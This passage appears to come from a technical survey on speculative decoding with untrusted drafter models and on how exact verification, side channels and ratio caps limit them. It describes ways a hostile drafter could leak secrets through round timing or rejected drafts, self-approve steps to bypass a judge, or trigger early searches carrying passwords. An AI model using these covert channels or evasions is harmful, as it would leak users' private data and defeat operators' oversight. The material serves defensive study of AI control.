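An exact distribution also matters when a model learns from its own text. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) generates answers (rollouts). The training program scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. On-policy methods assume the rollouts come from the current policy. If they come from another distribution, the data are off-policy, and the program estimates the effect of each update for the wrong model.

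Suppose the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and A earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.5. With the hypothetical replacement fault above, A appears only 44 percent of the time, so the estimated reward is 0.44. The program could correct this by giving each A a weight of 0.5/0.44, but only if it knew the actual distribution of the rollouts. That distribution is harder to calculate under a relaxed rule, and the program can't make the correction if the fault goes unnoticed.

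Rollouts take up much of the training time, which makes speculation attractive. *SPEC-RL* (2025) uses the model's own earlier answers as drafts. When a question recurs, the current policy checks the old answer, keeps the tokens before the first rejected one, and generates the rest. This made rollouts two to three times faster without reducing math accuracy across Qwen and Llama models and three training algorithms. A setting controls how much old text the method reuses.

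Rollouts are exactly on-policy only if the acceptance test is exact and the first new token after a rejection comes from the residual distribution. If that token came from the current policy instead, the output would be biased toward the old policy. Stable accuracy doesn't show that the rollouts were exactly on-policy. Reusing answers from training also violates the proof's assumption that p doesn't depend on which draft the drafter drew. The policy has already been trained on the old answer, so a well-rewarded answer has become likelier partly because it was drawn. The effect of one answer among many thousands is probably small, but the exactness theorem doesn't cover it.

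Rounding causes a further mismatch because the software that generates rollouts often differs from the software that trains on them. Khan and Kumar R cite earlier work in which two programs running the same weights gave different token probabilities, and sometimes different top choices. An exact acceptance rule can't remove that difference, because each program computes a slightly different p.

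## What a drafter can affect when the text is unchanged

Even with exact arithmetic and correct code, the exactness theorem covers only the emitted text. A drafter can still affect how long the text takes to generate and how much it costs. It can also leak private information through output timing or rejected drafts, and some drafters can read the target's internal calculations.

### Slower text

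A drafter can slow the system down by proposing tokens that the target almost always rejects. Each round then adds one token, and the drafting time is wasted. In Chen and colleagues' setup, with four drafted tokens per round, each output token would take 21.3 milliseconds, about 50 percent longer than the 14.1 milliseconds it takes without a drafter. A drafter on another computer could also reply late, so the verifier needs a limit on how long it waits.

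Three 2026 studies measured deliberate slowdowns, but they used ordinary drafters and added text to the prompt to make the drafter and target disagree more often. *Mistletoe* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cut the average speedup by about half on dialogue, programming and math prompts. With a math prompt and an EAGLE-3 drafter, the speedup fell from 5.47 to 1.83 times. *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raised the average time for a math answer from 26.05 to 42.29 seconds. Block verification and hierarchical verification did not prevent the slowdown. Answer times rose by 65 and 66 percent with these methods, compared with 62 percent under the token-by-token rule.

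In *Speedbumps*, Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026) tested seven drafting methods. One of their two attacks reduced the average speedup by 12 percent on programming and 37 percent on summarization. In the worst case, EAGLE-3 went from 5.68 tokens per target pass to 1.77, so the target needed 3.2 times as many passes per token. With sampling, the same drafter's speedup on summarization fell from 2.78 times to 0.96 times, slower than using no drafter.

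Token counts are more reliable here than speedups. Sun and colleagues report that for a Medusa drafter on math, the speedup fell from 3.39x to 1.46x, but tokens per pass fell only from 2.51 to 2.32. Fewer accepted drafts can't explain most of the drop in speedup. Across all their tests, tokens per pass fell by 27 to 29 percent.

The added text also changes the answers, because the target reads it too. In the summarization test by Jones and colleagues, the quality score fell by almost half. When they penalized changes to the target's output, most of the lost math accuracy returned, but most of the slowdown disappeared. The attack by Wang and colleagues lowered math accuracy only slightly, from 82.1 to 80.2 percent, but it lowered the share of programming problems solved from 83 to 68 percent. Judging by the reported times and speeds, it also made the programming answers about 1.7 times as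 long.

An untrusted drafter can cause rejections without changing the target model's input. The answers stay the same, so no test of their quality can reveal the rejections.

### Falling back to the target alone

The simple defense is to monitor how many tokens each round produces and stop drafting when the number is too low. In Chen and colleagues' setup, a round with four drafts takes as long as 1.51 ordinary target passes, so drafting saves time only if rounds produce more than 1.51 tokens on average. A system that stops drafting below this point loses little more than the time already spent drafting. Jones and colleagues suggest such a fallback but leave its overhead to future work.

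Switching off the drafter doesn't change the output distribution if the switch takes effect from the next token, because that token has distribution p given its prefix, whatever happened in earlier rounds. But the system must keep the current round's result. If it discarded the replacement token after a rejection and sampled from the target alone, it would repeat the double-counting error described earlier.

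Low acceptance can result from a bad drafter, difficult text, a hostile input or a fault in the target. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses drops in acceptance to look for backdoors in the target, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger in the input sets off. For one backdoored Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, the acceptance rate was 0.56 on clean inputs and 0.24 on inputs with the trigger. With a different backdoor, the trigger raised the rate from 0.52 to 0.64. A fallback is therefore a good way to limit slowdowns, but it doesn't reliably identify a hostile component. A drafter could also keep acceptance just above the threshold indefinitely, though the operator would then lose only the speedup.

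### What packets reveal

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes leaks through speculative decoding as the mirror image of slowdown attacks, because the attacker observes the varying speed instead of causing it. Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model generates it. Encryption hides the content of each packet but not its size or arrival time. If the system sends each round's tokens together, a larger packet means the target accepted more draft tokens, and the pattern of packet sizes depends on the text.

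In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) recorded packet sizes for 50 medical questions and trained a classifier to recognize each question from new recordings. Random guessing would succeed 2 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0.3, the classifier identified every question when the drafter retrieved text from a database, and 95.2 percent of them when the drafter was a small separate model. On a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles away, with an EAGLE drafter, it identified 77.6 percent of the questions at a temperature of 0.3 and 24 percent at 1. These results assume that the attacker has a list of the possible questions. When the researchers rephrased the questions, accuracy fell to between 19 and 40 percent on the three systems they tested this way.

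The drafter's own data can leak too. When the target accepts several tokens at once from a retrieval drafter, those tokens must be in the drafter's database. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours by prompting the system and watching which tokens arrived together.

Timing alone can also reveal what a conversation contains. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used it to distinguish medical from programming conversations on open-source systems, with a success rate of at least 89.5 percent after about ten messages. An attacker who could add questions to the user's prompt could also test a guess about the first digit of a secret number in that prompt, with a success rate of 97.2 percent. Timing is easier to disturb than packet size, though. In the vLLM test above, at most 14.4 percent of the questions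 could be identified from timing alone.

Turning off speculative decoding would not remove all such leaks. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) looked for questions about money laundering in encrypted traffic from 28 commercial models, with an attack that doesn't rely on any particular speedup method. They project that, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were on this topic, for 17 of the models an observer could find 5 to 20 percent of those conversations with no false alarms. According to *NetEcho* (2025), padding the model provider's packets doesn't protect an application that receives the text and streams it to its own users.

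All these studies observed ordinary drafters. A hostile drafter could use the same channel to send a secret from the prompt to an accomplice who watches the traffic. It would signal a 0 by proposing nonsense, so that the round produces only one token. It would signal a 1 by drafting honestly, which produces more than one token 70 percent of the time if the acceptance rate is 0.7. By our own information-theoretic calculation, this can carry about half a bit per round. A six-digit code contains about 20 bits, so sending it would take at least 40 rounds. That would fit in an answer of a few hundred tokens, even with some error correction.

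With four drafts per round, this drafter would still produce about 1.7 tokens per round, which is above the fallback threshold of 1.51, so the fallback wouldn't stop it. Drafter-invariant rules don't stop it either, because they fix the text but not the number of rounds.

### Secrets in rejected drafts

Rejected drafts can carry much more information than timing can. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single token can encode up to 15.6 bits, so two tokens are enough for the six-digit code.

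In *Answer-Only Disclosure*, Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) study systems in which a small drafter on the user's device reads a private document and a cloud server runs the target, which is given only the question. In their example, a user asks whether a $5,000 transfer is possible. The drafter has read the bank statement and writes that the balance of $12,480 covers it. The target rejects this draft and answers that the transfer depends on the balance. The answer contains nothing private, but the server has received the balance in the draft.

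The paper proves that this leak can be total. Suppose the drafter always proposes a token that encodes the secret, and the target gives that token zero probability. The target rejects the token every time, and the residual distribution is then p. Since p doesn't depend on the secret, the answer reveals nothing about it, even though anyone who sees the rejected draft can recover the whole secret.

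The audit hid a random six-digit code in each of 96 documents. Half of the questions asked for the code and half were about something else. With exact speculative decoding, the code never appeared in an answer. But in 5 of the 48 sessions that asked for it, all six digits reached the server inside rejected drafts. None of the other 48 sessions sent the full code. These counts are a lower bound on the leakage because they exclude sessions in which only some of the digits arrived. The drafter was an ordinary model with half a billion parameters, drafting answers to the questions. A hostile drafter could send the code every time.

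If the operator runs both models, rejected drafts leak only if something stores or displays them. Logs, debugging tools and interfaces that show drafts before the target has checked them could all expose a secret. Deleting the drafts prevents this, but the operator needs them to compare a drafter's proposals with its reported probabilities. A log that only auditors can open would still allow that comparison, but an attacker who got into it could read the secrets.

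A user can't make a remote server delete what it has received, so the drafts must stay on the device. In Yuan and colleagues' alternative, the server proposes likely tokens with their probabilities. The device draws each token itself and sends back only the beginning of the answer, up to the first disagreement. They prove that these messages reveal nothing beyond the answer, whatever the server does, but the proof doesn't cover the timing of the messages. In the audit, the code reached the server only in answers. This system no longer reproduces the target's distribution, because it is designed to let the answer use the private document.

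### What the drafter can read

Medusa and EAGLE drafters read the target's hidden states, the numbers its layers compute for each token. EAGLE-3 uses states from early, middle and late layers. These drafters normally run in the same process as the target and share its memory.

Malicious weights alone can change only q. A drafter that comes with its own code is more dangerous. If that code runs inside the target's process, it could read other users' text, alter the target's probabilities or replace the verifier's random numbers. The theorem would then no longer apply, because the system might not be computing p.

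Isolation means running the drafter in a separate process that receives only the text and returns only proposals. This rules out drafters that need hidden states, which are the fastest ones. In Jones and colleagues' math tests without an attack, a separate 68-million-parameter drafter gave a speedup of 1.54 times, compared with 3.44 for EAGLE-3. Some of that difference is probably due to the separate drafter's small size. A method that copies matching phrases from the text so far, with no neural network, did about as well as the separate drafter, with speedups of 1.53 times on math and 1.97 on summarization. Its code is simple enough for an operator to inspect.

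Separate processes can still affect each other through shared hardware. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), a program on one graphics processor estimated the length of answers from a model running on another processor in the same server. The attack worked on six of nine newly started model processes.

### The price of closing each channel

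In Wei and colleagues' tests, making every packet the same size reduced the question classifier's accuracy to chance but multiplied the text data sent by 230. Adding up to 48 random bytes multiplied the data by only 5 to 9 and brought accuracy close to chance for two systems, but accuracy for the retrieval drafter remained at 27 to 34 percent. Sending the tokens from 20 rounds together still left accuracy at 52 percent for that drafter and made users wait longer between updates.

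To hide timing, Carlini and Nasr propose sending a message at fixed intervals, leaving it empty whenever no token is ready. An observer can then learn only the time at which the answer ends. But a slow drafter can delay the ending, and a recipient who can decrypt the messages can see which ones are empty.

To remove that influence as well, the operator would have to release tokens no faster than the system could produce them if the target rejected every draft. In Chen and colleagues' setup, that is one token every 21.3 milliseconds, which is slower than the 14.1 milliseconds without a drafter. Completely hiding the drafter's effect on timing therefore eliminates the user's speedup, although the operator still saves target passes whenever drafts succeed.

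| Measure | Channel it closes | What stays open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting rejected drafts on the operator's machines | Content of the drafts | Number of accepted drafts | Little computation, but the loss of audit evidence |
| Sending a remote server only the beginning of the answer | Content of the drafts | Timing | A modeled 5.4 seconds of communication per math answer, or 29.6 if the device sends one token at a time (Yuan and colleagues) |
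| Equal packet sizes | Packet sizes | Timing | 230 times as much text data |
| One message every 10 milliseconds | Gaps between messages | When the answer ends | 50 to 300 percent more data, almost no delay |
| One message every 80 milliseconds | Gaps between messages | When the answer ends | Under 10 percent more data, 4 to 13 milliseconds of delay per token |
| A separate drafter that sees only text | Access to the target's states and memory | Shared hardware | A speedup of 1.54 times instead of 3.44 on math |

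## Verifying reasoning steps, whole answers and actions

The rules so far check tokens, either one at a time or together in a block or tree. But two good answers can have few tokens in common, and an AI agent's actions usually matter more than its wording. Some systems therefore check larger proposals, such as a reasoning step, a whole answer or a call to an outside tool. As proposals grow, preserving the output distribution exactly requires a lot of computation for text, but still requires little for some actions.

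### Whole answers under the exact rule

The one-token proof holds for any proposal whose probability both models can compute. This includes whole answers, because a language model can compute the probability of a finished text in one pass. Let P(y) be the target's probability for a whole answer y, and Q(y) the drafter's. Replacing p and q with P and Q in the accept-or-resample rule gives whole answers exactly the target's distribution.

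Long drafts rarely pass. If the overlap is 0.9 at every position and the positions are independent, a 100-token draft passes all 100 token tests with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.003 percent. Token-by-token checking keeps the tokens before the first failure, whereas a whole-answer check discards the entire draft.

A single test on the whole answer can accept more often than separate tests on each token, because a token the drafter proposes too often can offset one it proposes too rarely. In the two-token example that Sun and colleagues use to explain block verification, a single test accepts both tokens two thirds of the time, compared with four ninths for separate tests.

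How much cancels depends on how the models disagree. Suppose that at each position the drafter puts 10 percent of its probability on tokens the target never produces, and divides the rest among the other tokens in the same proportions as the target. Nothing cancels, and the acceptance rate for 100 tokens stays at 0.003 percent. Now suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 under the target and 0.45 and 0.55 under the drafter. The overlap per token is again 0.9, but the joint test accepts about 32 percent of 100-token answers. At 1,000 tokens it accepts about 0.15 percent, so even in this favorable case the test is impractical for long answers.

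### Drawing a replacement answer

After a rejection, the system must sample from the residual distribution over whole texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. Zhou and colleagues note that computing this residual would require the joint probabilities of all possible continuations, which is infeasible.

The system can sample from the residual without computing it, using a method from the statistics paper *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings* (2017). The target writes a complete answer y, and the system keeps it with probability 1 − min(1, Q(y)/P(y)). Otherwise, the target writes new answers until the system keeps one by the same rule.

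This method is exact, but it saves no work. If the overlap between P and Q is v, the system rejects the draft with probability 1 − v. It then needs 1/(1 − v) attempts on average, because each attempt succeeds with probability 1 − v. The two factors cancel, so the target generates one complete answer on average, however good the drafter is. This is the same amount of generation as with no drafter, and the system must also produce and check the draft.

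A better drafter makes the target's work less predictable without reducing the average. With an overlap of 0.9, the target writes nothing for nine answers in ten, but writes ten complete answers on average for the other one. The variance in the target's work grows without limit as the two distributions get closer.

Consensus sampling (Kalai et al.) can abstain instead of finding a replacement, but its output no longer has the target's distribution.

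### Scoring each reasoning step

Reasoning models write a long chain of steps before they answer, and much of that text is routine arithmetic or restatement. In *SpecReason* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a small model drafts each step and a large model scores it from 0 to 9. If the score reaches a threshold, such as 7, the step stays. Otherwise, the large model writes a replacement. Scoring takes about as long as generating one or two tokens, because the large model reads the step in one pass and produces a single digit.

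*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a separate process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps of a solution. In the main experiments, the system keeps a drafted step if its score is at least 0.7 out of 1.

The paper also derives the output distribution. If w(y) is the probability that a drafted step y passes, and R is the overall rejection rate, the system outputs y with probability

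w(y) × q(y) + R × p(y).

Here p and q are the two models' distributions over whole steps. The same formula describes *SpecReason*, with the large model's score determining w. The output is the drafter's distribution with the low-scoring steps removed, plus the target's distribution scaled to replace the removed probability.

Suppose the possible steps are A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the target and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 under the drafter. If the judge approves A and B but rejects C, the output probabilities are 0.30, 0.66 and 0.04. B is 2.2 times as likely as under the target. C still appears occasionally because the target replaces rejected steps and the system doesn't score the replacements. If the drafter always proposed B, the system would always output B, however unlikely B was under the target, so the rule doesn't limit the ratio of output probability to target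 probability. Neither scheme is exact, and Pan and colleagues describe theirs as an approximation.

The reward paper proves that, for a given limit on how often the target writes, a fixed threshold gives the highest expected reward, as measured by the reward model. The theorem does not protect against a hostile drafter, which would try to write steps that score well but lead to the wrong conclusion.

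### Speed and accuracy of scored steps

With 32-billion-parameter targets and 1.5-billion-parameter drafters, Pan and colleagues report that *SpecReason* was 1.4 to 3.0 times as fast as the target alone and 0.4 to 9.0 percent more accurate. Part of the gain in accuracy came from the limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, because the drafters wrote less and so more answers finished within the limit. In one comparison on AIME, the accuracy advantage was 16.2 percent with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 4.7 percent with 8,192.

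In *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of scoring with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. They also tested accepting steps at random and their own method, which compares each drafted step with one generated by the target. The figures below are percentages for a 32-billion-parameter target and a 1.5-billion-parameter drafter from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family.

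| How a drafted step passes | GSM8K, steps accepted | GSM8K, correct answers | AIME, steps accepted | AIME, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone, no drafts | | 91.8 | | 70.8 |
| At random | 50 | 88.3 | 40 | 59.6 |
| Target's score is at least 7 | 97 | 82.1 | 81 | 37.9 |
| Target's score is at least 9 | 93 | 85.9 | 39 | 58.3 |
| Same meaning as the target's own step | 63 | 92.8 | 47 | 69.2 |

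On AIME, the stricter threshold accepted about as many steps as random choice did and gave about the same accuracy. The scores therefore seem to have carried little useful information there, although the uncertainty is more than five points either way.

In a later test, reported in *ConfSpec*, Liu and He (2026) also found that scoring loses accuracy when answers have room to finish. They ran *SpecReason* with the same family of models on five benchmarks. The target alone averaged 82.0 percent accuracy. With a threshold of 7, *SpecReason* averaged 64.8 percent and ran 1.72 times as fast as the target alone. With a threshold of 9, it averaged 76.5 percent and ran slightly slower than the target. Teams with competing methods ran both retests, and they used different targets from those in Pan and colleagues' main experiments. Pan and colleagues found that a weaker judge needed a stricter threshold.

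Having the large model write the first 40 steps raised accuracy from 33.2 to 37.3 percent and increased the time per answer from 270 to 293 seconds. SecureSD similarly checks the first tokens exactly.

A process reward model did better in math. Reward-guided decoding with a 7-billion-parameter drafter and a 72-billion-parameter target solved 88.0 percent of the competition problems in MATH500, compared with 83.2 percent for the drafter alone and 85.6 percent for the target alone. It used about 4.4 times fewer arithmetic operations than the target alone. This is the best argument for judging steps instead of matching the target's distribution, because a rule that matches the distribution exactly could beat the target only by chance.

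The advantage depends on having a suitable judge. On AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, the judge was a reward model trained on complete answers, and there was little tuning. The system's answers beat a reference model's 18.9 percent of the time, compared with 24.5 percent for the target alone.

Scoring can also leave the target out. In one math setup, the drafter solved 48 percent of the questions without the target writing any steps, so the reward model was the only protection against a bad drafter on those questions.

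### Comparing a step with the target's own

The method in the last row of the table gives the judge an easier task. The drafter writes several steps in a row. The target then writes its own version of every step in parallel, each from the same earlier text as the drafted step. A 7-billion-parameter judge compares each pair. The system keeps the drafted steps before the first pair that differs in meaning and uses the target's version of that step.

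This is a loose form of the sample-and-match rule. It would be exact if the judge required identical wording, but such matches would be rare. When only the meaning matches, the system has to keep the drafter's wording, because the target wrote its next step as a continuation of that wording. With a perfect judge, a hostile drafter could choose a step's wording but not its meaning. A real judge, however, might overlook a changed sign or file name.

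Fu and colleagues found that accuracy ranged from about two points below the target's to about one point above it. The method ran 1.04 to 1.71 times as fast as the target alone, and up to 2.11 times as fast when combined with token-level speculative decoding. Since the target still generates its own version of each step, the method reduces waiting time but not the target's computation.

Accuracy on AIME fell from 69.2 to 64.6 percent when the drafter proposed eight candidates per step instead of one, and the extra drafting removed all of the speedup. With a larger judge, accuracy fell less, from 69.0 to 67.3 percent. These differences are within the noise, but they fit a general problem that a drafter with more attempts has more chances to produce an error the judge misses.

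*ConfSpec* saves time by using the drafter for part of the judging. The drafter compares its own step with the target's and outputs a verdict and a confidence. *ConfSpec* accepts the verdict if the confidence is high enough and otherwise uses the target's. Liu and He report speedups of up to 2.24 times with accuracy equal to the target's, and state that the output matches the target's distribution "up to verification errors". In a preliminary test with a confidence threshold of 0.9, the drafter's confident verdicts agreed with the target's 81 percent of the time for one model family and 87 percent for another.

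An untrusted drafter could easily defeat this arrangement by approving all its own steps with full confidence, so the target's judgment would never be used.

Other methods use signals from inside the models. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) accepts a step if its tokens have high enough probabilities and the model's attention links them to the question or to earlier accepted steps. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) compares the drafted reasoning with the target's internal states, partly because language models can be biased and unreliable judges. Both methods accept steps by judging them, so neither exactly preserves the target's output distribution.

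### Guessing an agent's next action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search or a change to a file, and reads the result. Much of an agent's time goes on waiting for one call to finish before it can make the next. Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, use guesses to overlap these calls:

1. The agent makes a slow call, for example by asking a large model for the next move in a chess game.
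2. Meanwhile, a fast model guesses the response.
3. The system works out which call the agent would make next if the guess were right, and starts that call early.
4. When the real response arrives, the agent determines its real next call. If the system has already started a call to the same function with the same parameters, the agent uses its result. If not, the agent makes the call in the usual way.

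This is sample-and-match at the level of actions. The agent continues only from the real response, so a guess only affects when a call starts. If guessing doesn't change the results of the calls, the agent takes the same actions as it would without a guesser, however inaccurate the guesses are.

In chess, the main model was GPT-5 set to reason at length, and the guesser was the same model set to reason briefly. With three guesses per move, one was right 54.7 percent of the time, and games took 19.5 percent less time. In a simulated online shop, the system correctly predicted 22 to 38 percent of calls. For questions that required several Wikipedia searches, three guesses included the right call up to 46 percent of the time.

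The basic method can save at most half the time. After a correct guess, the agent uses the early call without starting another guess, so calls overlap only in pairs. If guessing takes no time and each guess is right with probability p, the expected fraction of time saved over a long run is p/(1 + p). For p = 0.547 this is 35 percent, and the measured saving was lower partly because the guesser also takes time. Guessing several actions ahead raises the limit to p but wastes more calls.

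Ye and colleagues describe two earlier systems that apply similar ideas to planning. In the first, built by Hua's team in 2024, a fast model proposes several steps of a plan and a stronger model verifies them. A 2025 extension by Guan's team learns how many steps to propose.

### When an early action is safe

Exactness requires a strict match, because if the system reused the result of a similarly worded search, the fast model's wording could affect what the agent read.

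Early calls that turn out to be wrong must also have no lasting effects. Ye and colleagues assume that such calls have no visible side effects outside the system, or that the system can undo them. Deleting records and placing orders don't normally meet this condition. Ye and colleagues suggest that a later correction, such as a refund, can sometimes repair a wrong action, but this is weaker than undoing the order because the seller has still seen the order.

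*AOSpec* (2026) extends the method to tools that change files or start processes. It runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose changes the system can reverse. The method still excludes actions whose effects the sandbox can't contain.

The early call must also return what a call at the proper time would have returned. Suppose an agent transfers money and then checks the balance. If the system starts the balance check before the transfer finishes, the call matches exactly but returns the old balance. The system has to detect when a result is out of date, or avoid making early calls that depend on an action still in progress.

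If the guesser is untrusted, "no side effects" must be defined more strictly. Ye and colleagues count web searches among the calls that usually meet their condition, but a hostile guesser could trigger an early search that contains a password. The search company would receive the password even if the agent never requested that search. This is the same leak as a secret in a rejected draft, except that the secret can now reach an outside party. An operator could prevent this by allowing early calls only to tools that run inside its own systems.

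Ye and colleagues also tested a version that acts before the check. A fast model adjusted an operating system's scheduling every second, and a slower model overrode it every 10 to 15 seconds. The pair found the best setting in 10 to 15 seconds, while the slow model alone took about 200 seconds. This works well for a setting that the slow model can overwrite, but a hostile fast model would control the scheduling for up to 15 seconds at a time.

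### Where exactness stays cheap

Keeping the output distribution exact takes little extra compute for tokens, because one pass of the target model gives the probabilities needed both to accept drafted tokens and to replace rejected ones. For actions, the main model still makes every choice itself, and comparing its call with the predicted one takes almost no time. Starting slow calls early saves time, so the method saves the most when choosing an action and carrying it out take similar amounts of time.

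The target can't list every alternative reasoning step or whole answer, and having it write its own version uses the computation that the operator hoped to save. An operator who wants long answers to follow the target's exact distribution should therefore verify them token by token or in short blocks. An agent can also combine exact methods by having its main model choose an action with token-level speculative decoding while the system starts a guessed action. If the conditions for exactness hold for both methods, the agent's behavior has the same distribution as it would without either drafter.

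Unlike these exact methods, scoring lets some of the drafter's ability carry over to the output, as the MATH500 result shows, but it also lets a hostile drafter influence the output.

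## When the untrusted model is the more capable one

An operator usually wants help from an untrusted model because it can do things the trusted model can't. Exact rules prevent that kind of help, whether they check tokens, blocks or whole answers.

### Why an exact rule adds no ability

Let p be the trusted model's distribution over whole answers, and let E be any set of answers. An exact rule outputs each answer y with probability p(y), so the probability that the output is in E is the sum of p(y) over E, the same as if the trusted model worked alone.

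E can be the set of harmful answers or the set of correct ones. If the trusted model solves a problem 20 percent of the time and the drafter 90 percent, the system solves it 20 percent of the time.

Rules that exactly preserve the trusted model's output distribution suit a small untrusted drafter rather than a more capable one, because they can improve only speed, and only if the drafter is faster than the verifier. Suppose each step of a large untrusted drafter takes ten times as long as a pass of the trusted verifier. With four drafts per round and an acceptance rate of 0.7, a round takes as long as 41 verifier passes and produces 2.77 tokens on average. The trusted model alone would be about 15 times faster.

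### What a ratio cap permits

An operator who wants more capability than the trusted model has must let the output distribution change. If each whole answer is at most C times as likely as it would be under the trusted model, the probability of a harmful answer is also at most C times the trusted model's.

The cap limits success in the same way. If the trusted model succeeds at a rate of 0.2 and does harm at a rate of 0.001, a cap of 5 could make success certain while keeping harm at or below 0.005. But if the trusted model solves a problem once in a million attempts, raising its success rate to 0.1 takes a cap of 100,000, which makes the bound on harm useless. A cap helps only on tasks where the trusted model succeeds much more often than it does harm.

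The operator also has to know the trusted model's harm rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody can generally compute this rate exactly, because there are too many possible texts, so it has to be bounded. If 10,000 answers to a prompt contain nothing harmful, the operator can be 99 percent confident that the harm rate for that prompt is below about 0.00046. With a cap of 10, the guarantee is then 0.0046. Guaranteeing one in a million under the same cap would take about 46 million harmless answers.

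### Choosing among trusted answers

One way to enforce a cap is for the trusted model to write n answers independently and the untrusted model to choose one. The untrusted model returns only a number between 1 and n, and the operator outputs the stored answer with that number.

The untrusted model can choose an answer y only if at least one of the n answers is y, which has probability at most n × p(y). The ratio cap is therefore n, however the untrusted model chooses. If an event has probability x for each answer, it has probability at most 1 − (1 − x)^n for the chosen answer.

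| Trusted answers | Highest success rate, if each answer succeeds with probability 0.2 | Highest rate of any event with probability 0.001 per answer | Most information the choice can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0 bits |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.005 | 2.3 bits |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.010 | 3.3 bits |
| 100 | Over 0.999 | 0.095 | 6.6 bits |
| 1,000 | Over 0.999 | 0.63 | 10 bits |

With ten answers to choose from, a helpful untrusted model that recognizes correct answers raises the success rate from 0.2 to 0.89. A hostile one that looks for harmful answers can't raise the harm rate above 0.01, but it can reduce the success rate to about one in ten million by picking a correct answer only when all ten are correct.

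The last column matters if the untrusted model has access to a secret. Each choice among ten answers can carry at most one decimal digit, so the model needs at least six choices to pass on a six-digit code.

This method is called best-of-n when a score determines the choice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a known bound, ln n − (n − 1)/n, on the KL divergence between the method's output and the original distribution. For ten answers the bound is 1.40, well below the logarithm of the ratio cap, ln 10 ≈ 2.30. A rare harmful answer can still become almost ten times as likely.

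### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a method that makes better use of a cap. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top n percent of some trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take. If it keeps a fraction q, each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, and every other action becomes impossible. The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

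Taylor proved that a quantilizer with q = 1/C gets the highest average score possible when no action may become more than C times as likely. It raises the highest-scoring action to C times its original probability, then the next highest, and continues until the probabilities add up to one.

The cap holds for any ranking, so an untrusted model can supply the ranking. Suppose the trusted model writes 100 answers, the untrusted model ranks them, and the operator picks at random from the top ten. An answer y has 100 chances to appear, and the operator picks each one with probability at most 1/10, so the cap is 10. Choosing the best of ten answers has the same cap. If each answer succeeds with probability 0.2, a helpful ranking gives a success rate of 0.89 with the best of ten and above 0.999 with this method, though the trusted model has to write ten times as many answers.

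*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) studies what happens when the score differs from what the designer wants. If the score can only overstate an action's true value, the quantilizer's average overstatement is at most 1/q times the average under the trusted distribution. This bound fails if the score can also understate the value without limit. The average error under the trusted distribution might then be small only because large hidden benefits cancel large hidden harms, and the quantilizer might select the harmful actions.

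Carey also compared quantilizers with agents trained to maximize a flawed score in three simple games. In one, a simulated robot earned points for leaning forward, and the maximizing agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximizing agents in all three games, but only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 in the robot game, clearly beat an agent that imitated the human players. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitating agent.

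Finding a sample in the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples, so a one-in-a-million selection takes about a million. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this makes the method uncompetitive with using a larger model, and that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous to the extent that it becomes more powerful. A reply published with the post says that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the distribution they sample from. Both points are compatible with the cap, which limits how much danger the selection can add but can't make the trusted distribution safer.

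### Consensus sampling

In consensus sampling, the method by Kalai and colleagues, the operator doesn't need to know which model is trustworthy. The operator assumes that at least s of k models are safe. With two models and s = 1, each round works as follows:

1. The system picks one of the two models at random, and that model writes an answer y.
2. The system computes p(y) and q(y), the probabilities that the two models give to y.
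3. It accepts y with probability equal to the smaller of the two divided by their average.

The chance that y is both generated and accepted is min(p(y), q(y)), as in speculative decoding. After a rejection, speculative decoding draws a replacement from the residual distribution, while consensus sampling tries another round and abstains after R failures.

In the earlier example, one model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. One round outputs A, B and C with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and abstains 30 percent of the time. After three rounds, the probability of abstaining falls to 2.7 percent, and the output probabilities rise to 0.278, 0.417 and 0.278.

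The risk bound for any number of models has a short proof. In each round, the probability of outputting y is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give to y. This can't exceed the average probability that the s safest models give to y, since the s smallest numbers have the lowest average. Summing over all harmful answers, and then over R rounds, bounds the risk by R times the average risk of the s safest models.

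Kalai and colleagues also prove that consensus sampling is equivalent to a procedure that draws R answers from the safe models and lets the unsafe models influence only which of those answers, if any, is returned.

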